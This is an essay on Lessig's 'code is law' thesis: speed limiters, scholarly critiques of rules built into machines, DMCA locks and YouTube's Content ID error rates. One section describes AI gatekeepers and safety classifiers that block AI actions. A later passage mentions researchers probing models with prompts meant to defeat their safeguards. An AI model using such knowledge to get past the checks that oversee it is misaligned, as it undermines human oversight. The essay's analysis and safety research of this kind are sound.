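# Code Is Law and AI Gatekeepers: What Happens to Politics When Rules Are Built into Machines

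## What it means to say that code is law

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the slogan "code is law" famous with his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He meant that software governs what people do, much as legislation does, so whoever writes the software is in some sense making law. The idea applies beyond computer networks to any built-in rule, meaning a rule that a technical system carries out in place of people applying a text.

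Speed limits show how a rule written in law differs from one built into a machine. A driver can read a 55 mph sign and do 70 anyway. A police officer then has to decide whether to stop the car and whether a warning is enough. If the driver contests a ticket, a judge has to decide whether a dash to the emergency room excuses the speeding. A speed limiter removes all of those decisions by keeping the car below a set speed, however hard the driver presses the pedal.

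Several American states have passed laws that impose speed-limiting devices on repeat offenders (Hurd, *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*, 2026). Illinois will require one for drivers who commit two offences in a year (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*, 2026). In Virginia, a judge can now order one for a driver who does 100 mph (Carscoops, *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?*, 2026). The judge may also decide against it, so these schemes still leave some room for human judgment, but once the device is fitted, nobody considers the driver's reasons for speeding.

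### Four forces that regulate behaviour

Lessig started from the idea that law is only one of the things that stop people from doing as they like. In *The Constitution of Code* (1997), he listed law, social norms and "nature". In *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998), he added the market and renamed nature "architecture". His fullest account is in *Code version 2.0* (2006), the revised edition of his book, where he used smoking as his example.

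Law bars shops from selling cigarettes to people under eighteen and bars smoking on aeroplanes. Norms restrict smokers more than law does. Smokers ask before they light a cigarette in someone else's car, though not at a picnic, and those who get this wrong face other people's disapproval. The market regulates through price. Architecture here means how the manufacturer has made the cigarette. Nicotine makes it harder to give up, and a strong smell leaves fewer places to smoke it. Lessig drew the smoker as a "pathetic" dot with these four forces pressing on it, and the regulation a person faces is their sum.

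Architecture, the unfamiliar item on the list, was Lessig's word for the features of the world, natural or man-made, that limit what people can do. Examples include a wall that nobody can see through, a library without a wheelchair ramp, and a speed bump, which has the same purpose as a speed limit. Governments can use architecture on purpose, and sometimes they should. To stop the theft of car radios, a legislature could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could build radios that each work in only one car. Lessig thought the second remedy might well be cheaper and was certainly less barbaric.

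Software is the architecture of computer networks, and somebody always chooses how it works. As Lessig wrote, "Code is never found; it is only ever made." He had seen this at two universities where he taught. At Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and reach the whole internet anonymously. The technicians who designed the network had asked the provost, a scholar of free speech, whether to permit anonymous communication. He said yes because he thought the university should protect speech as fully as the First Amendment does. At Harvard, users had to register a machine before it could connect, and administrators could trace what each machine did. Both networks ran on the same basic internet protocols. Students at either university would have seen these arrangements as simply how the network worked, but in each case an administrator had decided whether to allow anonymity.

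Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, accepted that software regulates but denied that it is just another kind of architecture. Like walls and locks, software works automatically and prevents an act instead of punishing it. But it is also "plastic", by which Grimmelmann meant that a programmer can build almost any rule that she can state exactly. He imagined a virtual soda machine that refuses to serve any customer who has ever shaken another machine. A speed bump slows ambulances as well as joyriders, while a program could let the ambulance through if somebody wrote the exception. Software rules can therefore be as intricate as a tax code and still be enforced automatically. Software is also more fragile than law or physical architecture, because one wrong bit can break a program completely.

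### Two meanings of the slogan

Lessig's slogan describes how software constrains people, as law does. He was responding to a common belief in the 1990s that governments could never control the internet and that its users would therefore stay free. He replied that the internet's freedom depended on its design, which companies and governments could change. He knew that he was stretching the word "law". Lawyers pointed out that a statute reflects a society's conscious choice in a way that a program need not. He accepted the difference and said only that it was useful to ignore it "for a bit".

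Some blockchain users later gave "code is law" another meaning, as a claim about what is right. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on it that moves money automatically when certain conditions are met. Usually nobody can reverse the transfer. These users held that whatever a smart contract allows is legitimate, because the program is the agreement that everyone accepted. On this view, someone who exploits a flaw in a smart contract to take all its money has done nothing wrong.

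In Lessig's sense, a speed limiter regulates the driver, and whether it does so well or fairly is a separate question. In the blockchain sense, whatever the program allows is legitimate, so a driver who discovered that the limiter loses track of speed in tunnels would be entitled to race through them. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), Lessig wanted citizens to question the design of software as closely as they question the acts of Congress, but people who take the program as the last word on what is legitimate have no reason to do so.

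### How built-in rules differ from legal ones

Law and norms punish people after they act, whereas a built-in rule usually stops the act itself. Nobody walks through a brick wall "only to be punished later on", as Lessig remarked in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Grimmelmann pointed out that a system that must allow or refuse an act on the spot can use only the information available at that moment, and only the kinds its programmer thought relevant. A court can hear about the dash to the emergency room a month afterwards, but the speed limiter can take the emergency into account only if someone foresaw it.

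Built-in rules also execute themselves, meaning that they take effect without any person deciding to apply them. A lock, once installed, doesn't need the police, prosecutors and courts that laws rely on. Lessig's example was the American nuclear missile system, which originally relied on a crew in each silo to carry out the order to launch. The army's tests showed this to be increasingly unreliable, because crew members might not obey. Wiring all the missiles to one button on the President's desk would solve that problem, but it would also remove the last people able to refuse, and Lessig thought their judgment might be a check worth keeping. He saw the same danger in any unjust rule, since a government that can enforce it by machine does not need loyal staff to do so.

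A law can guide only people who know something about it, but a built-in rule can govern people who have no idea that it exists. A lock, for example, stops a thief whether or not he understands what is holding the door.

Code also limits discretion, the freedom of whoever applies a rule to waive or adapt it in a particular case. Legal theorists distinguish a rule, which fixes the answer in advance (55 mph), from a standard, which leaves the answer to judgment (drive reasonably). Grimmelmann considered software more rule-like than any legal rule. Even an exact statute leaves some discretion, because a person has to decide what the facts were and how to describe them. A program has no separate fact-finding stage that would allow this. Even a programmer who regrets the result in one case can only change the program for the next.

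A rule can be precise even if nobody can say what it is. Grimmelmann gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its program fixed its reply to every position in advance, so in his terms it followed a rule. But nobody, including its programmers, could state that rule, and anyone applying it by hand would have had to repeat millions of steps of calculation.

Most built-in rules begin as a text that somebody has to translate into a working program, which forces choices that the text left open. For example, under a statute that Lessig invented in 1999, web browsers would have a "kids-mode" that signalled to websites that the user was a minor, and the sites would then have to block anything "harmful to minors". The signal is trivial to program, but "harmful to minors" is a standard, and a programmer who wants a machine to apply it must replace it with something cruder, perhaps a list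 of words or sites. In Lessig's sketch, a government program would visit sites in kids-mode and collect whatever looked adult, but a human investigator would decide which sites had broken the law.

These features do not always come together. A doorman acts before the deed but has discretion, while a camera system that fines every speeding driver acts after the deed but can issue the fines without anyone making a decision. If such cameras covered every road, the result would come close to perfect enforcement, in which the authorities prevent every breach of a rule, or detect and punish it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a future of this kind at a conference in 1996, and Lessig opened his book with it. Real systems fall short because burglars pick locks and hackers get round software. They also produce false positives, where the system blocks or punishes a permitted action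 in error, and anyone affected needs an appeal route, a way to get the decision reviewed.

### AI gatekeepers and five questions

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that must approve an action before it can go ahead. The action may be a person's request to a chatbot, or a step that another AI system is about to take, such as running a program or making a payment. Modest versions already exist. AI companies run safety classifiers, which are smaller models that read requests and answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous. Some researchers propose gatekeepers with a far wider remit. The matter has become pressing because AI systems now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and they work faster than people can check each step. Like the speed limiter, a gatekeeper acts before the action happens and needs no one else to enforce its decision. It is less clear whether a gatekeeper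 has discretion. A language model can take an instruction like "drive reasonably" and apply it to a situation that no programmer foresaw, which fits badly with Grimmelmann's 2005 account. But a trained model may still be only a fixed procedure that nobody can put into words, like Deep Blue.

At a Harvard workshop around 1999, the computer scientist Jean Camp complained that there had been no public conversation about how code regulates. Lessig wrote in response that if code is law, people should ask who the lawmakers are, what right the public has to know the rule, and how the public might intervene. Five similar questions apply to any built-in rule. The answers show how much room the rule leaves for political contest, meaning the ordinary ways people learn of a rule, object to it and get it changed: debate, voting, litigation, protest and disobedience. Lessig feared that built-in rules escape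 political contest by hiding who is responsible, though critics have disputed how far that is true.

1. **Who wrote the rule in its working form?** A legislature may pass the text while a contractor's programmers settle what the machine will do.
2. **Could the people affected see it?** A speed limit stands on a sign. The program inside a limiter does not, and publishing it would help only those who can read code.
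3. **Could anyone decline to apply it?** This covers the officer who gives a warning and the silo crew that refuses to launch, and also any official with the power to switch the system off.
4. **How was it challenged?** People may sue, use an appeal route, campaign for a new law, or simply find a way round the machine.
5. **How long did change take?** An engineer can sometimes rewrite a program in an afternoon, far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but only after somebody with authority over the program has decided that it is wrong.

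## The argument that built-in rules escape politics, and its critics

Nobody wrote down the whole argument that built-in rules escape political contest in one place. Legal scholars put it together over about twenty-five years, and they disagree about parts of it. Assembled, it runs roughly like this:

1. Built-in rules govern what people do, as laws do.
2. Engineers and companies write most of them, and a government that orders one can hide its part in it.
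3. Once the system is running, nobody interprets the rule, and nobody can waive it for a person it treats badly.
4. If the system works, nobody can break the rule either.
5. Disobedience and leniency are two of the main ways in which a society finds out that a rule is bad and gets it changed.
6. So a bad built-in rule will tend to outlast a bad law.

Most critics challenge only one step of the argument. For example, showing that people can easily get around software weakens step 4 but doesn't address who wrote the rule.

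### Step 1: built-in rules govern people

The American law professor Joel Reidenberg made this case before Lessig's book came out. His *Lex Informatica* (1997) takes its title from the lex mercatoria, the customary law that medieval merchants developed for trade across borders. Reidenberg thought that the designers of computer networks were developing something similar. Their rules apply wherever the network reaches, rather than within a state's territory, and the network enforces them itself instead of relying on courts. He welcomed this and urged policymakers to encourage it. Katyal (2022) credits him with the backbone of Lessig's theory, though Lessig was much more worried.

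In a 2008 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee argued that people who repeated Lessig's slogan conflated two claims. He accepted that software constrains its users, but rejected the stronger claim that a sufficiently clever programmer can bring about almost any outcome she wants. One reason was that many ordinary concepts are hard to translate into code. A programmer in 2008 could only approximate a rule like "block messages critical of president Bush", and people would find ways round the approximation. Large systems also behave in ways their makers don't expect. Nobody looking at simple wiki software would have predicted an encyclopedia with a million entries, and a cable company that adjusts its network cannot know what millions of customers will do in response.

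Lee's point about concepts is outdated. He made it "barring major breakthroughs in AI technology", and those breakthroughs have come. A current language model can identify messages critical of a president, including most of the sarcastic ones. His point about surprises still holds, but it concerns what a designer can achieve overall. Step 1 requires only that a message stays blocked once a filter blocks it, whether or not the filter serves its owner's larger purpose.

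### Step 2: the rule-makers are hard to see

Kaminski (2023) draws from Reidenberg, as one of his main lessons, that people working in institutions outside the legal system regulate through technology. Nobody elects the standards committees and product teams that do this. In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022) compares the offices where companies write software to a legislature with no constitution to stop it from imposing whatever it likes. Diver, a former web developer, wants lawyers to examine how programmers produce code as well as what the code does. He argues that code that fails basic tests of legitimacy should not be released.

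People may not realise that someone has made a decision. Grimmelmann gave the example of programs for streaming music and video, most of which could not save files. Their makers had left this feature out on purpose, usually to suit copyright holders, but a user could easily assume that streaming had to work that way. A user who does suspect a decision may still be unable to find out who made it, because a large system combines rules from many programmers. When a web page fails to load, the cause could be a typing mistake, the connection, the server, or any machine in between. Users also see only one refusal at a time and never the rule behind it, so discrimination by a program against some group can be very hard to detect.

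Lessig worried more specifically that governments could regulate indirectly to get the results they wanted without facing the political consequences. In *Code version 2.0* he discussed a 1988 rule that barred doctors at federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion with their patients. A patient would naturally take her doctor's silence as medical advice, when it was the policy of the Reagan administration. Governments have used architecture in the same way. After American courts stopped enforcing agreements that kept black families out of white neighbourhoods, towns built highways without easy crossings and used railway tracks as dividing lines, though no law forbade anyone to cross. Lessig didn't object to indirect regulation, as with the car radios, so long as governments did it openly.

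The best-known story of this kind may not be true. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who planned New York's roads and parks for decades, had built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses. Winner said this kept poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, from getting to Jones Beach. Lessig repeated the story. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed it in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), pointing out that regulations already kept buses off the parkways, that other roads led to the beach, and that American parkways often had low bridges because they were cheaper. The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the clearances and found Moses's bridges lower than those on comparable parkways nearby, which leaves some suspicion that he built them low to keep buses out.

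If Joerges is right, most of the effect that Winner attributed to the concrete bridges came from a written ban on buses, which anybody could have read and campaigned against. This is a fair warning against seeing hidden rules in every object, but I don't think it refutes step 2, because the dispute is a good illustration of the problem. The ban had an author, a date and a text, while scholars were still measuring the bridges decades later to establish whether there had been a rule at all.

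### Step 3: nobody interprets the rule or waives it

When a parliament passes a written law, officials apply it and courts make the final decision on what it means. Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that writing the law as a program combines making, applying and interpreting it "into one stroke". Her example is a system that stops someone's welfare payments once a program rates them as a probable fraud. Someone had to choose how high that probability must be and write the threshold into the code before the claimant's case arose. Hildebrandt calls this freezing the future, because the program must contain an answer in advance for every situation, including those nobody thought of.

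Hildebrandt thinks vague legal terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are valuable, though they look like defects to a programmer. Because two people can read "reasonable" differently, a citizen can dispute an official's reading, and a court that chooses between them has to give reasons. A government can let people appeal against the program on such grounds, but that brings the vagueness back. Adding a person at the end of the process may not help much either if she doesn't understand the program's output or has no power to depart from it. In 2008, the legal scholar Danielle Citron had raised a related worry that automated decisions deprive people of due process.

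Diver calls the resulting condition "computational legalism". Legalism is the habit of following rules without asking what they are for, and he considers code an extreme case of it. A speed limiter shows most of the features he has in mind. It applies its rule mindlessly, on an empty road at three in the morning as much as outside a school. It has a sharp cutoff, so it allows 55 but not 56. It leaves no room for interpretation, so the driver cannot argue that "55" was meant for dry weather. It also takes effect immediately, before the driver can object. Diver also lists the limit that Grimmelmann had noticed, that a program recognises only the categories its designer gave it.

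The first of two good replies to this is that people can use discretion unfairly. A police officer who can let a driver off can also let off his friends, or stop black drivers more often than white ones. Calo (2010), in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, noted that several legal scholars had argued for more regulation by architecture because it discriminates less or works better. Grimmelmann also thought software was well suited to running stock exchanges and online auctions, where the rules are simple and traders mainly want the system to treat every bid alike.

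The other reply draws on Diver's own remedies. He wants designers to build in choice, delay and oversight, and to make clear who produced a system, what it is for and how it operates. If they can do this, mindless execution is something designers choose or fail to avoid, not a fixed property of machines. A limiter could have an emergency button that lifts the limit for ten minutes and records its use for a judge. So step 3 describes how built-in rules usually work when designers don't add such safeguards. Some critics go further and deny that trained AI models apply rules this rigidly at all.

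### Step 4: nobody can break the rule

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain argued that law had always had "flexible borders" because police and prosecutors use discretion and because outlaws exist. When software enforces a rule perfectly, both the discretion and the outlaws disappear. More recently, the legal scholar Noam Kolt has extended this worry to AI agents.

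Zittrain's main example was a patent case that TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders, won against the satellite-television company EchoStar for copying its technology. In August 2006, a court in Marshall, Texas, ordered EchoStar to disable the recorders in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes, millions of which were already in people's homes. Courts had long been able to seize infringing goods, but in practice they seized them from warehouses because searching house by house was impractical. EchoStar's boxes regularly contacted the company for new software, so it could disable all the recorders with one update. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold because of an appeal, and no recorders had been disabled.

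He called such products "tethered appliances" because the maker can change them after the sale and the owner mostly cannot. They allow three kinds of control. A maker can design out unwanted behaviour from the start (preemption), a court can order the maker to change devices already in use (specific injunction), and the device can report on its user (surveillance).

The British legal theorist Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for measures that remove people's choices by design. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, describe his example of golf carts that steer by GPS and cannot leave a set path. A "keep off the grass" sign tells golfers what they ought to do but leaves the decision to them. The cart gives no such instruction, and for Brownsword the question has changed from what is right to what is possible. This matters for politics because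 people who obey a sign know they are obeying something and can resent it.

In 2008, Zittrain wrote that built-in rules seldom achieved this and that Lessig's fears had not come true. Companies had tried to sell songs that expired after three plays and e-books that would not print, but most of these schemes had failed because skilled users cracked the restrictions or customers refused to buy the products. Zittrain expected this to change as people moved from personal computers, which could run any program, to phones and consoles that only the maker could alter. People did make that move, so his evidence against Lessig is weaker now than it was then.

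Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, offers a more general account of how people get out from under rules. He compared the programmer to a tax lawyer, who cannot rewrite the tax code but can find gaps in it. A group that dislikes a law can try to change it, by lobbying or litigation, or it can try to avoid it. People will pay for some means of doing either when

expected benefit > (expected punishment − reduction in punishment) + cost of the means

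Suppose a driver gains $50 from doing 80 mph where the limit is 55. The fine is $500 and the police catch one speeder in five, so speeding costs him $100 on average and he obeys the limit. A perfect radar detector that sells for $40 would cut his expected fine to zero, leaving him $10 better off if he buys it and speeds. He could instead campaign to repeal the limit, but that would cost $100,000. If all 100,000 drivers in the state shared the bill, each would pay $1 for a benefit worth $50. They won't, because they are not organised and each would gain from repeal whether or not he paid. A radar detector helps only the person who buys it, so he doesn't need other drivers to cooperate.

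Wu was writing about programs that help people avoid written laws, chiefly the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, but the same calculation applies to a built-in rule. A driver whose car has a speed limiter compares his $50 with the cost of defeating the device, including any penalty for tampering, instead of with a speeding fine. Step 4 is false where that cost is low.

But getting round a rule does not repeal it. Wu observed that file-sharing gave computer-savvy listeners something like a private repeal of copyright, while other people kept paying for music. If a built-in rule works like this, those best able to understand and criticise it have the least reason to do so. Wu also warned against generalising from copyright, which was unusually weak because it relied on policing a small number of distributors and few people thought it wrong to copy music at home. Acorroni (2025), in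 *From codex to code*, replies that file-sharing exposed the law's failure to adapt, not a weakness in code. That seems fair, since in Wu's account people successfully used software to get round the law.

### Step 5: disobedience and leniency help to change rules

Calo uses the history of Prohibition to make the case for disobedience. President Hoover appointed the Wickersham Commission to find out why the ban on alcohol wasn't working. It found that even an enormous and often brutal effort could not stop everyone from drinking, because many people would not comply. The commission did not recommend repeal, but repeal followed in 1933. A few years later, a doctor at a chemical plant noticed that workers who handled disulfiram felt ill when they drank. Doctors now prescribe it to alcoholics. Calo asks whether the government would have put disulfiram in the water supply of Chicago or Los Angeles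 if its effect had been discovered earlier. He thinks probably not, because nobody thought in those terms then, but if the government had done so, the commission would have had no mass disobedience to report.

Disobedience can also bring a rule before a court. When police arrest someone for breaking it, a judge has a real person and real facts to consider. Calo remarks that under perfect enforcement Rosa Parks never gets to the front of the bus. Four other black women brought the lawsuit that ended bus segregation in Montgomery, Alabama, among them Claudette Colvin, whom police had arrested at fifteen for refusing to give up her seat. But their suit, Parks's arrest and the year-long boycott that followed it all began with women who stayed in their seats, which the bus had no means of preventing. Calo adds that when a system makes an offence impossible, prosecutors have nothing to prosecute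 and judges have nothing to review.

Lenient officials send a similar signal. England still hanged forgers in the early nineteenth century. Many jurors found this monstrous and acquitted people who were plainly guilty. In 1830 bankers, the main victims of forgery, petitioned Parliament to abolish the death penalty for it because they wanted a punishment that juries would impose. Parliament did so for most forgeries two years later. If a machine had convicted every forger, the bankers would have had no reason to complain.

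Grimmelmann explains why programmers miss such signals. A programmer can tell that her program is applying its rule, but not what people think of the results. By contrast, prices move when a market works badly, and judges make exceptions when a law does. Law also tends to wait until someone complains, which gives people room to settle matters in their own way. Whalers had at least three customs for deciding who owned a harpooned whale, depending on the species and the waters, and courts mostly let them follow these customs. A program that immediately assigned each whale an owner would have overridden all three without its programmer hearing of them.

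Lee Tien, a civil-liberties lawyer, pointed to a slower effect: a government that regulates through architecture can distort people's norms, which they form by living with a technology and arguing about it. American courts, for example, ask whether a caller in a phone booth could reasonably expect privacy, and a door on the booth strengthens that expectation. If a government required booths without doors, callers would gradually stop expecting privacy there, and a court that later judged the policy would apply a standard that the policy had lowered.

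All this makes disobedience and leniency sound better than they are. In September 1955, less than three months before Parks's arrest, an all-white jury in Mississippi used its discretion to acquit the two men who had murdered Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old. Nobody wants to preserve the freedom to commit murder for the sake of the debate it might provoke. Calo grants that the hard question is whether anyone would really want a government to refuse to make murder impossible if it could. The value of being able to break a rule depends heavily on how likely the rule is to be wrong and how much harm each breach does.

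Leniency can also keep a bad law in force. Ulysses S. Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew of no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. If the police let respectable people off, those people have no reason to object. On this view, a machine that fines everyone, including the mayor, should provoke more political contest than a police force that fines only the poor. This is probably the most serious objection to step 5, and it leads to the opposite prediction.

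Another objection is that the law does not always require people to break a rule before they challenge it. American courts will hear a challenge from someone who faces a credible threat of prosecution, and a person whom a machine has wrongly blocked already has an injury to sue over. That person still needs to know that the rule exists and whom to sue, so much depends on step 2.

### Step 6: bad built-in rules last longer than bad laws

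The conclusion depends on a comparison between code and law, so it can fail if law is worse than its admirers suppose. Hildebrandt and Diver contrast code, which executes itself, with legal rules, which people must interpret and can therefore contest. Veitch (2025) replies in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that some legal rules are closed to contest too. A supreme court cannot question its own authority to decide cases without ceasing to be a supreme court. Anyone who wants to challenge a law must do so in legal terms, before legal institutions, and has no say in that requirement. At this level, he writes, law "functions exactly like code". He also points out that law has protected arbitrary power for very long periods. Until the 1990s, a husband in England could rape his wife without committing a crime.

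That last example is strong, but it supports both sides. The exemption survived for centuries in a country that prided itself on the rule of law, so contestable rules can last a very long time. It ended in 1991, when prosecutors charged a husband with attempted rape and the courts, up to the House of Lords, refused to let him rely on it. Officials applied the law in a way the old rule did not allow, which a program would not have done. Veitch expects someone to ask why the law could not change in the same way to protect citizens from AI. He answers that it might, but only by throwing out basic elements of modern law such as property, rights and legal personality. He may be right about those, but the disputes over built-in rules are mostly about ordinary rules, such as a speed limit or the conditions for a welfare payment, and law is clearly more open at that level than he allows.

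Ződi and Bódig object, by contrast, that theorists of code exaggerate how much has changed. They do not expect code to replace law. In a modern state, higher-level rules govern how rules are made, and courts can review the process. If a legislature requires speed limiters, drivers can challenge the statute even if they can't dispute the limit while driving. This reply works well for rules that a government has openly ordered, but less well for a rule that a company adopted on its own, for reasons it never published.

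Built-in rules are also not obviously slow to change. An update could have disabled millions of EchoStar recorders overnight, or repaired them just as quickly, and no legislature works at that speed. But it may take a long time to persuade the person who controls the update that something is wrong.

### What to look for in real cases

The argument leads to several expectations that a real system could bear out or contradict:

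- **Authorship.** The rule that the machine applies will differ from the text that authorised it, and it will be hard to say who settled the difference. A named official who answers for the working version would count against this.
- **Visibility.** People will discover the rule by running into it, and many will not recognise it as a rule.
- **Discretion.** Where nobody can decline to apply the rule, the same mistake will repeat across many cases before anyone stops it. If systems with human reviewers do no better, then step 3 matters less than Hildebrandt and Diver suppose.
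- **Challenge.** Following Wu, people with the skill to get round the system will do that instead of fighting it, and everyone else will remain bound.
- **Time.** Correction will come late, and from outside: a court, a legislature, a journalist. Grant's remark suggests the reverse, that a machine which spares nobody will make enemies fast and won't last long.

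## Copyright locks and upload filters

Copyright owners began building their rules into machines in the 1990s, so copyright provides the longest record of how such rules work in practice. A digital lock, such as the encryption on a DVD, controls what people can do with a work they already have. An upload filter checks what people post online against a library of protected works.

### How a lock can forbid what the law allows

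In American copyright law, fair use lets people use parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism and teaching. It is a standard, so a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the person took and whether the use hurts the market for the original. DVD encryption blocks copying regardless of these factors. Only licensed players can read the disc, and they don't make copies, so the encryption blocks a film lecturer who wants two minutes of *Vertigo* for a class as well as someone who wants to make pirate copies to sell.

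By itself, the lock would stop only people without the right software. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two other programmers released a program that broke it. But in 1998 the US Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or selling tools to do so. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that violating this section is separate from infringing copyright. The lecturer may have the right to show the clip and still break the law by unlocking the disc. In practice, the company that designs a lock decides which uses need its permission, and section 1201 gives that decision legal force.

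### Asking for an exemption

Congress expected this problem and set up a process for granting exemptions. Every three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain classes of works from the ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Anyone may file a petition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* requires evidence that the ban is more likely than not to hamper lawful uses of those works over the next three years. An exemption lasts three years, and someone has to petition again to keep it. It covers only the act of breaking the lock, so the lecturer may unlock her DVD, but selling her the software to do so is still banned.

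In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, for example whether a model gives biased answers. Researchers often test this with prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards, and they feared that section 1201 might apply. An existing exemption covered research into security flaws, but not bias. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office took three rounds of public comments on the new requests and refused this one in October 2024. The Register concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. A company can close a researcher's account for breaching its terms of service, and an exemption would not prevent that. She was probably right about the law, but after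 more than a year the researchers were still restricted by private contracts, on which no official holds hearings.

Film lecturers did better, winning an exemption in 2006 for clips from their departments' own libraries. When teachers asked for a wider one in 2009, the film studios' trade association showed officials a video of someone pointing a camcorder at a television, as a way to get clips without touching the lock. The Librarian granted a wider exemption in 2010 anyway. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemptions that came up for renewal in 2026, including those for clips used in documentaries, noncommercial videos, school lessons and online courses. All of these serve groups that can describe their needs in advance and find a lawyer to present them. The proceeding opens only every three years, so it doesn't help a person who needs to unlock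 one disc next week.

### How Content ID works

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over users' uploads. American law protects a platform from paying damages for what its users post if it removes infringing material when the owner complains. It does not require a filter, so Content ID goes further than the statute. The process has five steps:

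1. **Reference file.** A record label, film studio or its agent gives YouTube a copy of a work. It states which rights it owns and in which countries, and chooses what should happen to matching videos. It can block them, place advertisements on them and collect the money, or merely track who watches them.
2. **Match.** Software reduces each upload to a "fingerprint" of its sound and pictures and compares it with the reference files. If no recording matches, the software also compares melodies, which can catch a cover version.
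3. **Automatic claim.** The system carries out the owner's choice, usually without anyone looking at the video. In over 90% of cases the owner has chosen to take the advertising money.
4. **Dispute.** The uploader can object, for instance because she has a licence or considers her video fair use. Her objection goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release the claim or uphold it. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses.
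5. **Appeal.** If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to give way or to file a formal removal request under the DMCA. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and records a "strike" against the channel. Three strikes can end the channel. The uploader can still send a counter-notification, after which the claimant has to go to court to keep the video offline.

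So the person who made the claim is also the first to judge whether it was right, and a neutral judge gets involved only if somebody sues. YouTube does hold the advertising money during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins.

A match also doesn't prove infringement. The software can establish that a video contains forty seconds of a song, but the recording alone doesn't show whether the uploader is reviewing the song, has paid to use it, or is playing a piece whose copyright expired in 1920. In 2018 an Australian musician received five copyright claims on ten hours of white noise that he had generated and posted himself.

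### What a low dispute rate means

YouTube processed a record 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). According to YouTube's transparency report for 2025, uploaders disputed only 0.51% of these claims, or nearly 13 million, but won 67% of the disputes, or about 8.5 million.

YouTube presents the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works. In its *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023, Google said that disputes give uploaders the means to assert their rights. The 2024 figures give this view some support. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that rights holders made by hand that year, more than twice the rate for automatic claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Rights holders tend to make claims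 by hand where the software has found nothing, and those are likely to be the doubtful cases. If so, uploaders object more often when claims are weaker.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, attributes the same low dispute rate to discouragement. It reports that creators feel pressure not to dispute claims and fear losing their channels if they do. That fear is reasonable, because a creator who pursues several disputes over $30 of advertising money and loses them could also lose the channel she lives on. Many other uploaders presumably don't care about the claims. Someone who posts a wedding video with a pop song in it wouldn't have earned anything from it anyway, and the guests can still watch.

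A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a share *e* of all claims are wrong, and a share *d* of the people who receive a wrong claim dispute it and win. Then

e × d = 0.51% × 67% ≈ 0.34%

If every uploader who receives a wrong claim disputes it and wins, only 0.34% of claims are wrong. If one in ten does, 3.4% are wrong, and if one in a hundred does, 34% are. YouTube's data are consistent with all three rates. Even the 0.34% is uncertain, because uploaders also win when a claimant with a valid claim misses the deadline.

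Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, avoided this uncertainty by looking at totals. According to YouTube's first published figures, uploaders won about 2.2 million disputes in the first half of 2021. Keller, a copyright-policy specialist, took this as proof that overblocking is real. "Overblocking" is a little strong, since most of those claims diverted money and left the video up, but he was right that a tiny percentage can represent a great many people.

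Finding the true error rate requires uploading videos whose legal status is already known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune?* with several thousand private videos. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have caught. They found the matching technology advanced, and blamed the false positives on "copyright trolls", who claim works they don't own. Major record labels got much better protection than independent ones, an imbalance they traced mainly to YouTube's policy on who may use the system. The first figure is the share of lawful test videos that received a claim, not the share of claims that are wrong. Most of the videos that Content ID flags in ordinary use may well contain someone else's song. But an error rate anywhere near 45% for lawful uploads is very hard to reconcile with the idea that people rarely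 dispute claims because claims are rarely wrong.

### Testing filters from outside

The Israeli legal scholars Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren had tried this method years earlier. In *Black Box Tinkering* (2017), they argued that publishing an algorithm does little to make its owner accountable, because few people can read the code and a system that learns from data keeps changing. They wanted the public to experiment on live systems instead.

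In 2013, Perel and Elkin-Koren's team made pairs of clips to upload to Israeli websites, according to *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a database of copyright research. In one pair, one clip had harmless footage with copyrighted music, and the other had only the footage. If a site blocked only the clip with music, the music must have been the reason. The team then sent the sites removal requests and watched what happened to each clip.

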